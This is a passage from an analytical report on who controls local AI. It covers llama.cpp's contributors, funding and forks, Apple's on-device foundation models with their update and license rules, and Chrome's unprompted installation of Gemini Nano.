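Individual contributors' share of merged changes fell from about 65% in the first months to about 30% by 2026, as the share from company employees and the core team rose. The project also grew, so individuals may be doing as much work as before while paid engineers do more. Some volunteers also became paid engineers. *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026) was written by a contributor who discovered llama.cpp as a final-year student in 2023 and now works for Hugging Face. The salary presumably gives this contributor more time for the project,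 but it also gives one company more influence over how that time is spent.

The companies that make the models contribute very little. In more than half of the 69 model families with at least five merged changes, the model's own developer wrote none of them. Developers wrote 6.7% of the changes concerning their own models, while core maintainers wrote 34.4% and people of unknown affiliation wrote 30.2%. Only seven companies contributed anything. One of them is IBM, which has an employee on the llama.cpp team who looks after its Granite models.

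This is evidence both for and against the claim that local AI spreads power. Model developers get free labor from volunteers, who make their products usable on millions of machines. But developers don't control the program that runs their models and can't stop its maintainers from supporting a competitor. By March 2026 llama.cpp could run 104 model families, and Chinese companies had produced more of the designs than American technology giants had.

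Lee and colleagues contrast zero contributions from model owners with a median of 40 per backend from hardware vendors. That comparison is unfair to the model owners, because the 40 includes changes from everyone who worked on a backend. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the roughly 800 changes to the CUDA backend. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a private capacity.

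### Chip makers and the neutral backend

By March 2026 llama.cpp had 17 hardware backends, including ones for chips by Apple, Intel, Huawei and Qualcomm. Most of these companies sell few or no AI chips for data centers, where Nvidia dominates, but they can compete in home computers. Versions for Nvidia's CUDA made up 24.3% of llama.cpp's downloads from GitHub, versions for Apple's chips 8.7% and versions for Huawei's 6.3%. A customer who can run the same GGUF file on several makers' chips is less tied to any one of them.

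Nvidia's rivals have also used the work done for its cards. AMD and the Chinese company Moore Threads wrote thin layers of code that replace CUDA instructions with their own equivalents, so their cards can use the most actively maintained backend without anyone rewriting it.

Vulkan matters because it belongs to no single chip maker. Nvidia contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan backend before late 2024, but by 2026 it was making about half of the changes. One of these changes used a Vulkan feature that exists only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' cards could follow. Lee and colleagues read Nvidia's involvement as an attempt to steer the open alternative toward its own products.

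The counts of merged changes show that Nvidia gained influence over Vulkan, but not that anybody lost by it. An extra route for Nvidia's cards doesn't make an AMD card slower, and some of Nvidia's other changes may have helped every owner. It would be more worrying if maintainers had neglected or rejected improvements for other cards, but the counts can't reveal that. The researchers acknowledge that pull requests measure engineering work, not how many people use the result or how important it is. A change to a default setting, for example, could affect more users than a hundred repairs to a rarely used backend.

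The risk to owners would build gradually. If most of the people who understand the Vulkan code work for Nvidia, owners of other cards will depend on Nvidia's engineers to maintain it. Those owners could still run today's version, but new models might work well only on Nvidia's hardware.

### How much power does Hugging Face have?

Hugging Face began in 2016 by making a consumer chatbot. It changed course when transformers, a free library it had published for working with language models, became more popular than the chatbot. By 2023 it was reportedly earning about $70 million a year, largely from private, managed versions of its platform. Its business therefore depends on open models staying popular and on people still getting them from Hugging Face.

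The company hosts the models, wrote much of the code that converts them for llama.cpp, added the feature that downloads them from its hub, and now pays the people who decide what goes into the runtime. Lee and colleagues say the company is close to becoming an "obligatory passage point", a term from sociology for a place everyone must go through to get something done.

Hugging Face's reach has grown since their data ended. In September 2026, Sun (2026) announced in *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants* that transformers could also run compressed GGUF files, starting with some Qwen models on Macs. This gave owners a second program for the same files, but it comes from the same company. On the same day, Hugging Face (2026) announced that it had hired Jun Kim, who maintains a popular program based on MLX, Apple's framework for local AI. A Mac owner who leaves llama.cpp may therefore end up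 with another program that Hugging Face pays somebody to maintain.

Even so, Hugging Face has much less power over a local model's owner than OpenAI has over a ChatGPT user. It can remove a model from its hub, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working. Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have all invested in Hugging Face, and as rivals they would object to favoritism. It reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia because it did not want a single dominant investor.

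Owners can keep an old version of llama.cpp, but it cannot run a new model whose design it does not support, so people who want better models eventually have to accept the maintainers' changes. Version 1.0.0 removed 36 old functions, and developers whose apps still used them had to change their code or stay with an older version. EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026) reports that the team has promised to mark such changes more clearly in future.

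The arrangement also has advantages. Willison hopes that closer links between transformers and llama.cpp will let new models work on home computers as soon as they are released. If Hugging Face had not hired Gerganov's team, the team might have run out of money, which would have left owners nominally more independent but with worse software.

Lee and colleagues are right that control moved, but much of it also weakened. A cloud provider can stop a customer from using a model, whereas Hugging Face can make some models easier to find and run than others, and could stop paying for maintenance. Losing that funding would do more harm than favoring some models, because the license lets anyone continue the work but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

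### What a breakaway version would take

Llama.cpp's MIT license lets anyone start a fork, a separate continuation of the program, even as part of a commercial product. Copying the code takes seconds, but keeping up with the original is difficult. Its 7,681 merged changes average about seven a day over three years, and somebody had to review each one. A full replacement would have to maintain 17 backends and constantly add new models. Chinese companies alone introduced 16 new model designs in the six months to March 2026.

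As an illustration, suppose ten engineers could do this at $200,000 each per year. The total would be $2 million a year, too much for hobbyists but very little for a technology company. Ollama raised $65 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Ollama raises $65M for its open-model AI platform*), enough to pay such a team for more than thirty years. AMD, Intel and Huawei could afford it too. If Hugging Face began to mistreat companies that rely on llama.cpp, one of them would probably fund a replacement. Ordinary users would then have another company in charge, but that company would have just seen how easily it could be replaced.

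llama.cpp already has a serious fork, *ik_llama.cpp*, which runs models faster on ordinary processors and adds new ways of compressing weights, under the same license. But only its backends for ordinary processors and newer Nvidia cards work fully, so it is least useful to the people who might most want an alternative to Nvidia. Its maintainers ask people not to report problems with the other backends, including Vulkan and Apple's Metal, unless they are willing to help fix them, because the project has too few regular contributors.

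ik_llama.cpp is an active project. SourcePulse's *ik_llama.cpp by ikawrakow* counted 173 pull requests in 30 days in early 2026, not far below llama.cpp's monthly average of about 210 over its first three years, although the 173 may include proposals that had not yet been accepted. A small group can evidently improve a runtime very quickly, but it cannot easily support everyone's hardware as well.

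Staying close to the original takes less work. The maintainer of llama-cpp-rdna-boosts keeps a small set of changes for AMD cards and reapplies them to each new version of llama.cpp. A user reports in devnull.land's *AMD-specific fork of llama.cpp* (2026) that they raised one card's speed from 35 to 55 tokens a second. Llamafile, which packs a model and its runtime into one program, has worked in a similar way. According to daroc's *Portable LLMs with llamafile* (2024), the project carries its own copy of llama.cpp and sends improvements back to the original. These projects get around particular decisions by llama.cpp's maintainers but still need somebody to maintain the main version.

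A fork can also replace the original. A reader replying to daroc recalled EGCS, a breakaway version of GCC, a widely used compiler (a program that turns source code into software a machine can run). EGCS did so well that GCC's remaining developers joined it and it became the official version. So a fork may need to attract users only long enough to convince the original's maintainers that they could lose the project.

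AI is now reducing the labor of writing this software. devnull.land describes an "explosion" of new runtimes in late 2026, many of which their developers wrote almost entirely with frontier models. One of them, Strata, runs a heavily compressed 180-billion-parameter model on a computer with 16 GB of memory and a graphics card with another 16 GB. It gets some of its speed by favoring parts of the model already on the card, even when the model would normally use others. This changes how the model works, and few users could tell whether its answers had become worse.

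Easier programming makes the owner's right to leave more practical to use, but for now it depends on the same frontier companies that local AI is supposed to make less necessary. The new runtimes also tend to support only a few models or chips. They would be more useful as temporary alternatives to llama.cpp than as replacements for it, since llama.cpp has to work with almost every model and chip.

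### How many people run their own models?

More than a billion people use AI. No one has a reliable count of those who install a model on their own computer, partly because some of the software doesn't report back to its makers. The best available figure is from Ollama (2026), which said in July 2026 that it served 8.9 million developers. That would be less than 1% of all AI users.

The figure could be too high or too low. Ollama also rents out models in data centers, and it did not say how many of the 8.9 million run models at home or how often. But the total leaves out people who use only LM Studio, Jan or llama.cpp itself. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be under 3% of AI users.

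Other measures are less helpful. About 123,500 people had bookmarked llama.cpp on GitHub by August 2026, but most users of its apps would have no reason to. Hugging Face counts downloads of GGUF models in the millions, but one enthusiast can download dozens of files. Ollama also reports that 85% of the 500 largest American companies use its software, but not how many people at each company do.

A small group can still matter because developers build apps for other people. One developer who installs a runtime may bring local AI to thousands of people who never install one. But so far, llama.cpp has mainly given control over AI to people who are comfortable with software, and these numbers don't show that ordinary people have gained it.

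Even Ollama offers open models such as Kimi and DeepSeek through its own cloud service, where the amount of text processed has more than doubled each month on average. Its founders describe open models as AI's personal-computer moment, but their plans for the new funding include a larger cloud and "seamless hybrid inference", which divides work between the user's machine and Ollama's servers.

### Three proposals for keeping the software open

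Lee and colleagues want American policymakers to protect the software that makes published weights usable, as well as considering whether companies publish them. They propose an investigation, a compatibility rule and public funding.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would conduct the investigation. It can order companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of anything, and it used this power to examine partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. A new study could find out how much people depend on Hugging Face's formats and default settings, and which backends contain features for one maker's chips. Much of this is already public because anyone can read llama.cpp's code, but the code doesn't show how many users change a default or what chip makers have privately agreed with the project. Hugging Face may seem an odd target, since its revenue is modest and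 far larger firms control cloud AI. A narrow study of those two questions would still be useful, though it wouldn't change anything by itself.

The compatibility rule would require developers of open models above a certain size to supply conversion scripts for standard formats and a tested way to run the model on at least one backend other than CUDA. This would move work from volunteers to the companies that benefit from it, and it would cost little compared with training. IBM and Liquid AI, a maker of small models, already do some of this work voluntarily.

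However, a company that gives its weights away could avoid the rule by not publishing them, which would leave local users worse off. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against the Chinese companies that release many of the best open models. A size threshold would cover the largest models, which don't fit on home computers, and exempt the small ones that people run at home. The rule might even strengthen Hugging Face if regulators adopted the formats it already supports as the standard.

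The third proposal is public funding. Lee and colleagues want to extend a US National Science Foundation program that supports organizations maintaining important open software, so that it also covers runtimes and conversion tools. Governments can be unreliable funders, and a grant to llama.cpp today would partly pay for work that Hugging Face already pays for. Government money could also make maintainers reluctant to support models that the government dislikes, such as Chinese ones.

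The money would do more good if it went to people outside Hugging Face, for example to maintain Vulkan support for non-Nvidia graphics cards, or to keep a second team familiar enough with the code to take over. *ik_llama.cpp*'s contributors had the skill to build a faster runtime and the legal right to publish it, but there were too few of them to make it work on most kinds of hardware. A few million dollars a year could pay for the additional people, and owners would then have an alternative if Hugging Face lost interest.

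## Apple's on-device models

Most people will get on-device AI as a feature of their phone rather than by installing software such as llama.cpp. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power the AI features of iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple decides which model each device gets, when it changes and what apps may do with it.

### Two models on the device and three on servers

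Apple describes two on-device models in the research post that introduced them. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. It works with sound and images as well as text, and Apple uses it for Siri's new voices and for dictation.

Apple's Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters, which would normally make it too big for a phone. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) studied it on a MacBook Pro by watching what it read from storage, without opening any of Apple's files. The weights take up 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits each, which would still fill two-fifths of the memory on a 12 GB phone. Apple keeps them in flash storage, where a phone stores its photos and apps, and the device copies only the parts it needs into memory.

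Other models that use only some of their weights at a time, such as DeepSeek's V3, switch to a new set of "experts" (groups of weights) for every token, which is practical when all the experts are already in memory. Flash storage is too slow to load new experts that often. If it delivered 2 GB a second and each switch meant loading half a gigabyte, each token would take at least a quarter of a second.

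Core Advanced therefore selects its experts when it first processes the prompt. A small part of the model selects a set and loads it alongside the "shared experts" that every request uses, and together they work like an ordinary small model. In Simon's measurements, it selects again about every 32 tokens as it generates text. In the example above, that would cut the average loading time to about 8 milliseconds per token.

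Two seconds after a long request, Apple's model and its safety filters occupied 2.0 GiB of memory (a GiB is slightly more than a GB), while an open model of the same class occupied about 15 GiB. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the best open model that Simon ran, but it scored lowest of the four models tested. Although the test was small, the low score is consistent with Apple's advice to developers against using its on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

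Apple offers Core Advanced only on what it calls its most capable systems. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* mentions phones with 12 GB of memory, and *Apple Launches Third-Gen Foundation Models with 20B On-Device AFM 3 Core Advanced* (2026) names the iPhone 17 Pro. Other devices that support Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, get the 3-billion-parameter model, and older devices get neither model.

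The remaining three models run on servers. One does general work, one creates and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks that require tools. All three are part of Private Cloud Compute, a system that Apple says never stores users' data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. Until 2026 the system ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers, but Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

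9to5Mac's *Apple's new Foundation Models explained* (2026) quotes some of the safeguards. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, and it can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. For the most sensitive components, checking that a machine is running the right software relies on at least two independent vendors. These are serious protections, but few owners could verify them. Anyone can confirm that a model runs on their device by switching off the network and seeing that it still answers.

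For Siri, Apple's router selects either the on-device model or the server model. In other companies' apps, as Simon notes, the developer has to choose the server model explicitly, so the developer can promise users that an app will use only the on-device model.

### What Google contributed to training

Apple's post describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and reports that they started from a common foundation. Apple trained them on cloud TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out. The post doesn't mention Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, so it leaves open how much of Gemini's behavior Apple's models learned.

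*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) quotes Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, calling the models "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". It also reports that in January 2026 Apple signed a multi-year agreement to use Gemini models as the basis of its own. According to MacStories, Apple trained the server models on its own data, then refined them with data from Google's frontier models. MacStories only guesses that Apple did something similar for Core Advanced.

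Simon found a further clue in the tokenizer, the part of a model that cuts text into tokens. Core Advanced has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. The year before, Apple's vocabulary had about 150,000 entries. A student model can copy its teacher's percentages most directly if both divide text the same way, so the change fits with distillation from a Google model. Apple could also have adopted the vocabulary for other reasons, such as better language coverage.

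Google's role seems limited to training and the servers for Cloud Pro. *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (Miller, 2026) quotes Federighi, who leads Apple's Siri team, as saying that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers, none of the Gemini app's code and no Google Search. If the two companies stopped working together, the models already on people's phones would keep working, but Apple would have to find another teacher model for the next generation or train without one.

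Apple trained its previous 3-billion-parameter model by distillation from its own teacher model, which it made by expanding an existing small model (Apple, 2025). This cut the cost of training the teacher by 90%. In Apple's tests, human graders found the student competitive with 4-billion-parameter models from Alibaba and Google in English. Apple's server model did less well against competitors' models and was behind OpenAI's GPT-4o.

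Apple could therefore probably keep making phone-sized models on its own, and it needs Google most for the larger ones. But Apple is one of the world's richest companies and already had its own small model, and it still turned to a frontier developer for the next one. Smaller phone makers are even less likely to train a competitive model on their own.

### The model changes with the operating system

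Apple delivers new models through operating system updates. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists two in 2026, one with iOS 26.4 and one with iOS 27. Both times, Apple advised developers to retest their prompts, because the model inside their apps would change when a customer updated. Developers can't keep an app on the old model. *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Diagnostics*, a troubleshooting guide, lists this as a known gap and warns that accuracy may drop after an update. Owners can keep the old model only by refusing the whole update, including its security fixes.

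Most owners probably benefit from the changes. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Core's answer on 45.6% of prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%, with no preference on the rest. Some of the old model's wins must be chance, since a grader may prefer one of two equally good answers. But an update that improves the average answer can still give worse results on a particular task that an app depends on.

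Until iOS 27, developers could change the model's behavior by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the built-in ones. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, this required a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor, along with 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task or more than 5,000 for a complex one. Developers also needed Apple's permission to release the adapter to customers.

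Each adapter took up about 160 MB and worked only with particular versions of the operating system. When Apple changed the model, the developer had to train a new adapter. Under a developer license clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples*, developers agree to keep their adapters compatible with the current model, or their app may stop working with the current operating system.

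Then Apple ended support for adapters. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer whose apps used adapters asked when the tools for the OS 27 model would arrive. The answer was "Sorry, we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27." A reply in another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, directed developers to Core AI, a new Apple framework.

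Apple still uses adapters itself. Simon found that the model available to apps comes with one that Apple made. Simon guesses that Apple can retrain its own adapters for every release, while other people's would break each time. That would be a sensible reason for the decision, but it leaves only Apple able to adjust the built-in weights.

In iOS 18.4, Apple introduced ImageCreator, a tool that let apps generate pictures without showing Apple's own interface. *ImageCreator Is Deprecated* reports that it stops working in iOS 27, so apps could rely on it for about one major version.

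### Rules for developers and owners

Owners have the model's weights on their devices, but Apple's license forbids decompiling or reverse engineering its software, which is why Simon studied the model only from the outside. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can examine all of its weights.

Developers who use Apple's Foundation Models framework, the software through which apps reach the built-in model, must follow Apple's acceptable use requirements. They also agree to maintain "reasonable guardrails" in support of those requirements, according to the clause that Law Insider reproduces. Apple's developer license refers to a web page for the requirements and lets Apple update them from time to time. Apple can therefore prohibit a use it previously permitted, even if the app and the model's weights stay the same.

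Apple also enforces limits in software. Simon found two safety models of 300 million parameters each, which appear to screen requests before they reach the main model, and a list of tokens that the system is not allowed to output. These filters are separate from the main model, so Apple could change them without replacing it. In February 2026, Apple announced improved guardrails that would block harmless content less often. Developers whose apps had triggered the old guardrails had to wait for Apple's fix.

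Device owners are bound by a separate set of rules, the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms, which let Apple set usage limits and change them at any time. Apple may slow or suspend "unreasonable use", which it can judge by how often and how much people use a feature and how complex their requests are. It may also remove any feature without notice and end access for anyone who breaks the terms.

These terms cover all features that use Apple Foundation Models, with no exception for those that run on the device. Some of the wording clearly suits servers better, since someone who summarizes a thousand emails on an iPhone drains their own battery and doesn't slow anyone else's phone. Apple may never apply the limits to on-device use, but the terms don't promise owners that local AI will be free of Apple's usage rules.

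Apple's rules for using its models on the Mac can be unclear. In macOS 27, anyone can question the built-in model with a command called *fm*, and *fm serve* lets other programs on the same Mac do so too. Yet the legal notice for these commands bars people from using Apple's models through programs "except as expressly permitted". In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asks whether an app for sale may use *fm serve* for what seems to be its intended purpose. People who run llama.cpp on the same Mac don't need Apple's permission.

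### What an app may bring with it

Developers can avoid the built-in model by including another one in their app. Since June 2026, Apple's framework has accepted other models, including open-weight ones that run through MLX. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* also lists Claude and Gemini among the server models that apps can reach with the same code. Switching from Apple's model to a competitor's may therefore take little programming, although developers would still have to test and adjust their prompts.

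Mac developers can distribute apps themselves, which is how many people get Ollama and LM Studio. On an iPhone, apps reach the general public through the App Store "if selected by Apple", under the developer license. The license's other routes are for testers, registered devices and organizations. European Union law requires Apple to allow rival app stores, but most iPhone owners live elsewhere.

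App Store review gives Apple power over models that it didn't train. The license lets Apple reject apps containing material that it reasonably judges objectionable, and Apple could apply this to a model's output as well as to what the developer wrote. Developers who use Apple's system for downloading large files in the background, which would include a model's weights, must ensure the files also comply with the review guidelines.

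Apple also keeps changing its rules. AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026) reports that in June Apple gathered its terms on AI into a new subsection and clarified its rules on spam and near-identical apps. The magazine expects reviewers to look harder at AI apps that add little to a common model. Closer review could keep out a lot of junk, but it could also block a simple chat app whose main attraction is running an open-weight model privately.

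Apple has not used these powers to keep open-weight models off the iPhone, and its support for MLX makes them easier to include in apps. But Apple could still block them, and iPhone owners would have fewer ways around that than Mac owners.

### One app built in two ways

Suppose that in September 2025 a small company starts selling an iPhone app for home inspectors. An inspector dictates notes during an inspection, and the app uses Apple's built-in model to turn them into a report with fixed headings.

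The company pays nothing for each report, and notes about a client's house never leave the phone. But the model keeps putting damp under the wrong heading, so the company trains an adapter on 5,000 old reports, gets Apple's permission to release it, and puts the 160 MB file on a server for customers to download.

In early 2026, iOS 26.4 comes with a new model, so the company has to test the app again. In June it learns that adapters won't work in iOS 27. It can ask customers not to update, but few will agree to that for long. It can try to get the same results from the new model with better prompts. It can also send the notes to Apple's servers and give up the promise that they stay on the phone, or include its own model in the app.

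A change to Apple's rules could do more harm. If Apple banned the use of its model to write reports on which people base large purchases, the app's developer would have to remove its main feature or replace the model, even if the app still worked perfectly on every customer's phone.

If the company had used Qwen3-4B from the start and trained it on the same 5,000 reports, each customer would have to download 2 GB of weights, more than 12 times the size of the adapter. Downloads for 10,000 customers would total 20 terabytes instead of 1.6. The weights would also take up more storage on each customer's device. Five apps that each did this would need 10 GB for their models, whereas all apps share one copy of Apple's built-in model.

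Memory would be tight too, because the weights alone would take up all that an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use. Apple offers a permission that raises an app's memory limit, and *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) cites its documentation. A competitor could also keep some of its weights in flash storage, as Apple does, though it would need a model divided into experts. *Paging the Experts* (2026) describes software, built on Apple's MLX tools, that runs a public model on an iPhone this way. So competitors can copy Apple's main technique, but they have to do the engineering themselves.

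In return, the company would control when its model changed. Installing iOS 27 wouldn't alter the weights, and the company could use them in an Android version of the app. It could also serve people with older phones. *Introduction to Foundation Models* notes that MLX works on devices as old as the iPhone 13, although these would need a smaller model than Qwen3-4B.

| Event | App using Apple's model | App with its own weights |
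|---|---|---|
| A customer installs a new iOS version | The model may change, so the developer retests prompts | The model stays the same, but the developer checks that it still runs |
| Apple withdraws a tool such as adapters | The app loses its custom training | The custom training remains |
| Apple changes its acceptable use requirements | The developer complies or removes the feature | No effect if the app avoids Apple's framework |
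| Apple rejects the app | The developer loses the App Store | The developer loses the App Store |
| A new customer installs the app | No model to download | A download of about 2 GB |

The third row depends on how the app loads its weights. The clause that Law Insider reproduces applies to anyone who uses Apple's framework or the model behind it, so a company that ran Qwen3-4B through the framework might still have to follow Apple's requirements. It could avoid this by using llama.cpp or MLX directly, which would be somewhat less convenient.

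Most of this extra control goes to the developer. Unless the company adds a setting for it, the inspectors still can't choose the model, or refuse a model update without also refusing the app update. But their supplier is easier to replace than Apple, since they can buy another inspection app without buying another phone.

### What owners and developers get in return

Inference on Apple's on-device model is free, so developers can offer an AI feature in a free app without needing advertisements or subscriptions to pay for it. If an app had 50,000 users who each asked for ten summaries a day, and a cloud provider charged a tenth of a cent per summary, the developer would pay $500 a day, or more than $180,000 a year. With Apple's model, the developer would pay nothing for those summaries, however many users the app had.

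Developers have adopted Apple's framework. Cult of Mac reports that the video editor VLLO uses it to suggest music for each scene, and that Signeasy uses it to summarize contracts and answer questions about them. Austin Blake, the developer of Stuff, says the framework's simplicity made it possible to launch two features in one release. These companies and individuals might never have configured llama.cpp, let alone trained a model.

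According to *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (Charlton, 2026), Apple's free offer also covers its server models for developers with fewer than two million first-time App Store downloads. This helps small developers most, and it gives them a reason to build around Apple's models before they can afford anyone else's.

Apple's strongest reply to the complaint about control is that developers can now leave more easily. *Apple Is Open-Sourcing the Foundation Models Framework* reports that Apple promised in June to publish the framework's code, which would let developers use the same commands on their own servers. Together with support for other models, this makes Apple's model one option among several. The promise covers the framework but not the model's weights, so developers could move their app's code elsewhere but could not take Apple's model with them.

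Apple's on-device models strongly support the claim that on-device AI protects privacy. An inspector's notes or a signed contract can stay on the phone, and Apple says it doesn't train its models on users' private data or their interactions. The evidence that on-device AI protects continuity of access is weaker. The models work in a basement with no signal, but owners can't keep the model they have and also keep their operating system up to date.

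A developer who needs only summaries now has more bargaining power with OpenAI and Google, because Apple's on-device model provides them for free. But the developer has little bargaining power with Apple, which supplies the model, the operating system and, on the iPhone, the main route to customers. Using another model would remove the dependence on Apple's model, but the developer would still depend on Apple for the operating system and access to customers.

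Apple's models offer the least support for the idea that local AI lets more people shape AI. Apple and Google decided what went into the weights, and Apple decides what the filters block. Adapters gave outsiders a limited way to change the model's behavior, but only developers who could train them and get Apple's permission could use them. Since iOS 27, outsiders who want to change a model's weights have had to start with a model that isn't Apple's.

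## Gemini Nano in Chrome and Android

Google builds a small language model, Gemini Nano, into its Chrome browser and Android phone software. Apple's models run only on Apple's devices, but Chrome puts Google's model on computers that Google didn't make or sell. In the spring of 2026, many people discovered they had the model only when they tried to find out what was taking up 4 GB of their disk space.

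### How the model arrived

People had been complaining about the file on forums for more than a year before the computer scientist Alexander Hanff (2026) documented its installation in *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On April 23, Hanff set up a new Chrome profile on a Mac to audit 100 websites automatically. A program opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, with no keyboard or mouse input. The Mac's operating system logs every file that programs create or delete, and its log shows that Chrome created a folder for the model on the afternoon of April 24 and finished installing it 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. Chrome also downloaded a routine security update in the same idle period.

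Hanff published these findings on May 4. Later that week a reporter found the same file on their own Mac and agreed that Chrome never asks before downloading it, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*.

The file is named *weights.bin* and sits in a folder named *OptGuideOnDeviceModel*, and few owners would recognize it as an AI model. Chrome uses the model to warn people about scams, help them write, and organize their tabs. PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* notes that Google's documentation mentioned the downloads. But few people read a browser's documentation, and Chrome's AI features were on by default.

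Hanff considers the installation illegal in Europe, though this is one expert's reading of the law rather than a regulator's finding. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the person requested. A defender of Google could reply that people who choose Chrome have asked for a browser that keeps itself up to date, and that browsers have always added features without asking about each one. The dispute depends on whether Gemini Nano is part of the browser or a separate product. Hanff argues that it is separate, since Chrome works without it.

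The environmental complaint is weaker. Hanff estimated that delivering the model once to 100 million to 1 billion computers would emit 6,000 to 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 60 grams per computer, about as much as a gasoline car emits in a few hundred meters.

Owners could also misunderstand what the model did for their privacy. The version of Chrome that Hanff examined had an "AI Mode" button in the address bar, but anything people typed there went to Google's servers. The features that used the local model were in menus that most people rarely open.

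### Which computers get it, and how to remove it

Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), a guide for developers that Google last updated on November 12, 2026, describes how the model reaches a computer:

1. A website or browser extension calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions for the first time, for example to summarize an article.
2. Chrome runs a short test to estimate how fast the computer's graphics processor is.
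3. Depending on the result, Chrome chooses a larger version of Gemini Nano, with about 4 billion parameters, or a smaller one with about 2 billion. Some computers that do badly on the test can run the model on their main processor instead.
4. If the computer doesn't meet the requirements, Chrome downloads nothing. Otherwise it downloads the model in the background, even if the user closes the page.

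The blogger Voss lists the requirements as more than 4 GB of graphics memory, at least 16 GB of RAM and at least 22 GB of free storage.

Hanff's log seems to contradict the guide, because nobody had used an AI feature in that profile, but one of the 100 websites may have called a built-in function. The guide also mentions an exception for new profiles with scam detection turned on, where a website can start the download just by checking whether the model is available. This may have applied to Hanff's profile, which was a day old. Chrome may also have started the download by itself, since Hanff found the feature *OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload* active. In any of these cases, the owner would have had no part in the decision.

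Hanff cites Windows users who deleted the file and found that Chrome had downloaded it again. According to Google's guide, Chrome does not automatically download a model again after removing it, but the next website that calls a built-in function can start a new download. Hanff reports that in May, the only ways to keep the file off a computer were to change Chrome's experimental settings, use tools meant for corporate administrators, or uninstall the browser.

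By August, Google had documented an easier way to remove the model. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (Kerns, 2026) describes a switch labeled "On-device AI" in the System section of Chrome's settings. Turning it off removes the model and, unlike deleting the files by hand, blocks future downloads. A feature named *ShowOnDeviceAiSettings* was active in Hanff's Chrome profile in April, so Google may have been introducing the switch since the spring. Hanff objects that Google tied the settings and the download to the same rollout, so owners could not refuse in advance.

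According to Google's August guidance, Chrome also needs about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered internet connection and "sufficient device performance". The model itself still takes up only about 4 GB. Part of the difference may be room for updates, since Chrome keeps the old model while it downloads a complete new one. Chrome also deletes the model if the computer runs short of space. 20 GB is almost a sixth of the storage on a 128 GB laptop, so many owners of cheap computers will never get Gemini Nano. The rule stops Chrome from filling small disks, but it also means that people with better machines get free built-in AI first.

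### Any website can run it

When Voss described Chrome's AI functions, extensions could already use most of them, but ordinary websites had to join a Google trial. By November 2026, any website with a secure (HTTPS) connection could run the installed model, according to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* by the security company TrendAI. Nearly all websites now have such a connection. Chrome doesn't ask the user's permission, show that the model is running or limit how often a site may use it.

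Google's guide supports the point about consent. It describes checks on hardware and storage but no step where Chrome asks the user for permission, and it tells developers that model management "happens automatically in the background". It doesn't discuss indicators or limits, so the evidence for those two points comes only from TrendAI.

Google does not appear to have answered TrendAI publicly. Its general case for built-in AI, made to developers in 2025, is that websites can offer AI features without deploying or managing their own models. As with Apple's model, a small developer pays nothing for each answer, and the text doesn't go to an AI company's servers.

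The lack of a permission prompt is also less alarming than it sounds, because a website can give the model only text it already has, and websites have always run code on visitors' computers without asking. But a language model uses much more computing power than most web pages. A dishonest site could use its visitors' computers to generate thousands of fake product reviews, and the visitors would pay for the electricity. Without an indicator that the model is running, they might notice only that their laptops were hot.

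Other developers have found ways to ask users for permission. In October 2026, Opera previewed a feature that lets websites use local models on recent Macs. Vargas (2026), in *Opera wants websites to run AI on your laptop*, reports that users grant permission site by site. They must also agree to download the models, according to Levytam (2026) in *Opera Brings On-Device AI to Websites and Extensions on Mac*. Web Models API's *Models belong in every browser* proposes a common system for all browsers. A website would request a particular open-weight model, and the browser would ask the user for permission. Users could see which sites had access to which models and revoke that access, and sites would share one copy of the weights.

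This proposal would change both who chooses the model and who gives permission. In Chrome, a website must use whichever version of Gemini Nano Google has put on the visitor's computer. Under the proposal, the website's developer would choose the model, and the user could refuse it. Permission requests alone would not protect users very well, since most people click through cookie notices without reading them. A visible sign that the model is running and a limit on how much one site can use it would probably stop more abuse.

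### Updates that reach everyone

Chrome checks for a new version of the model whenever it starts, downloads any it finds in the background, and switches to it without restarting. It also checks daily for updates to the small sets of extra weights, similar to Apple's adapters, that specialize the model for jobs such as proofreading. Google's guide describes no way to keep an old version, so owners can accept the current one or turn on-device AI off.

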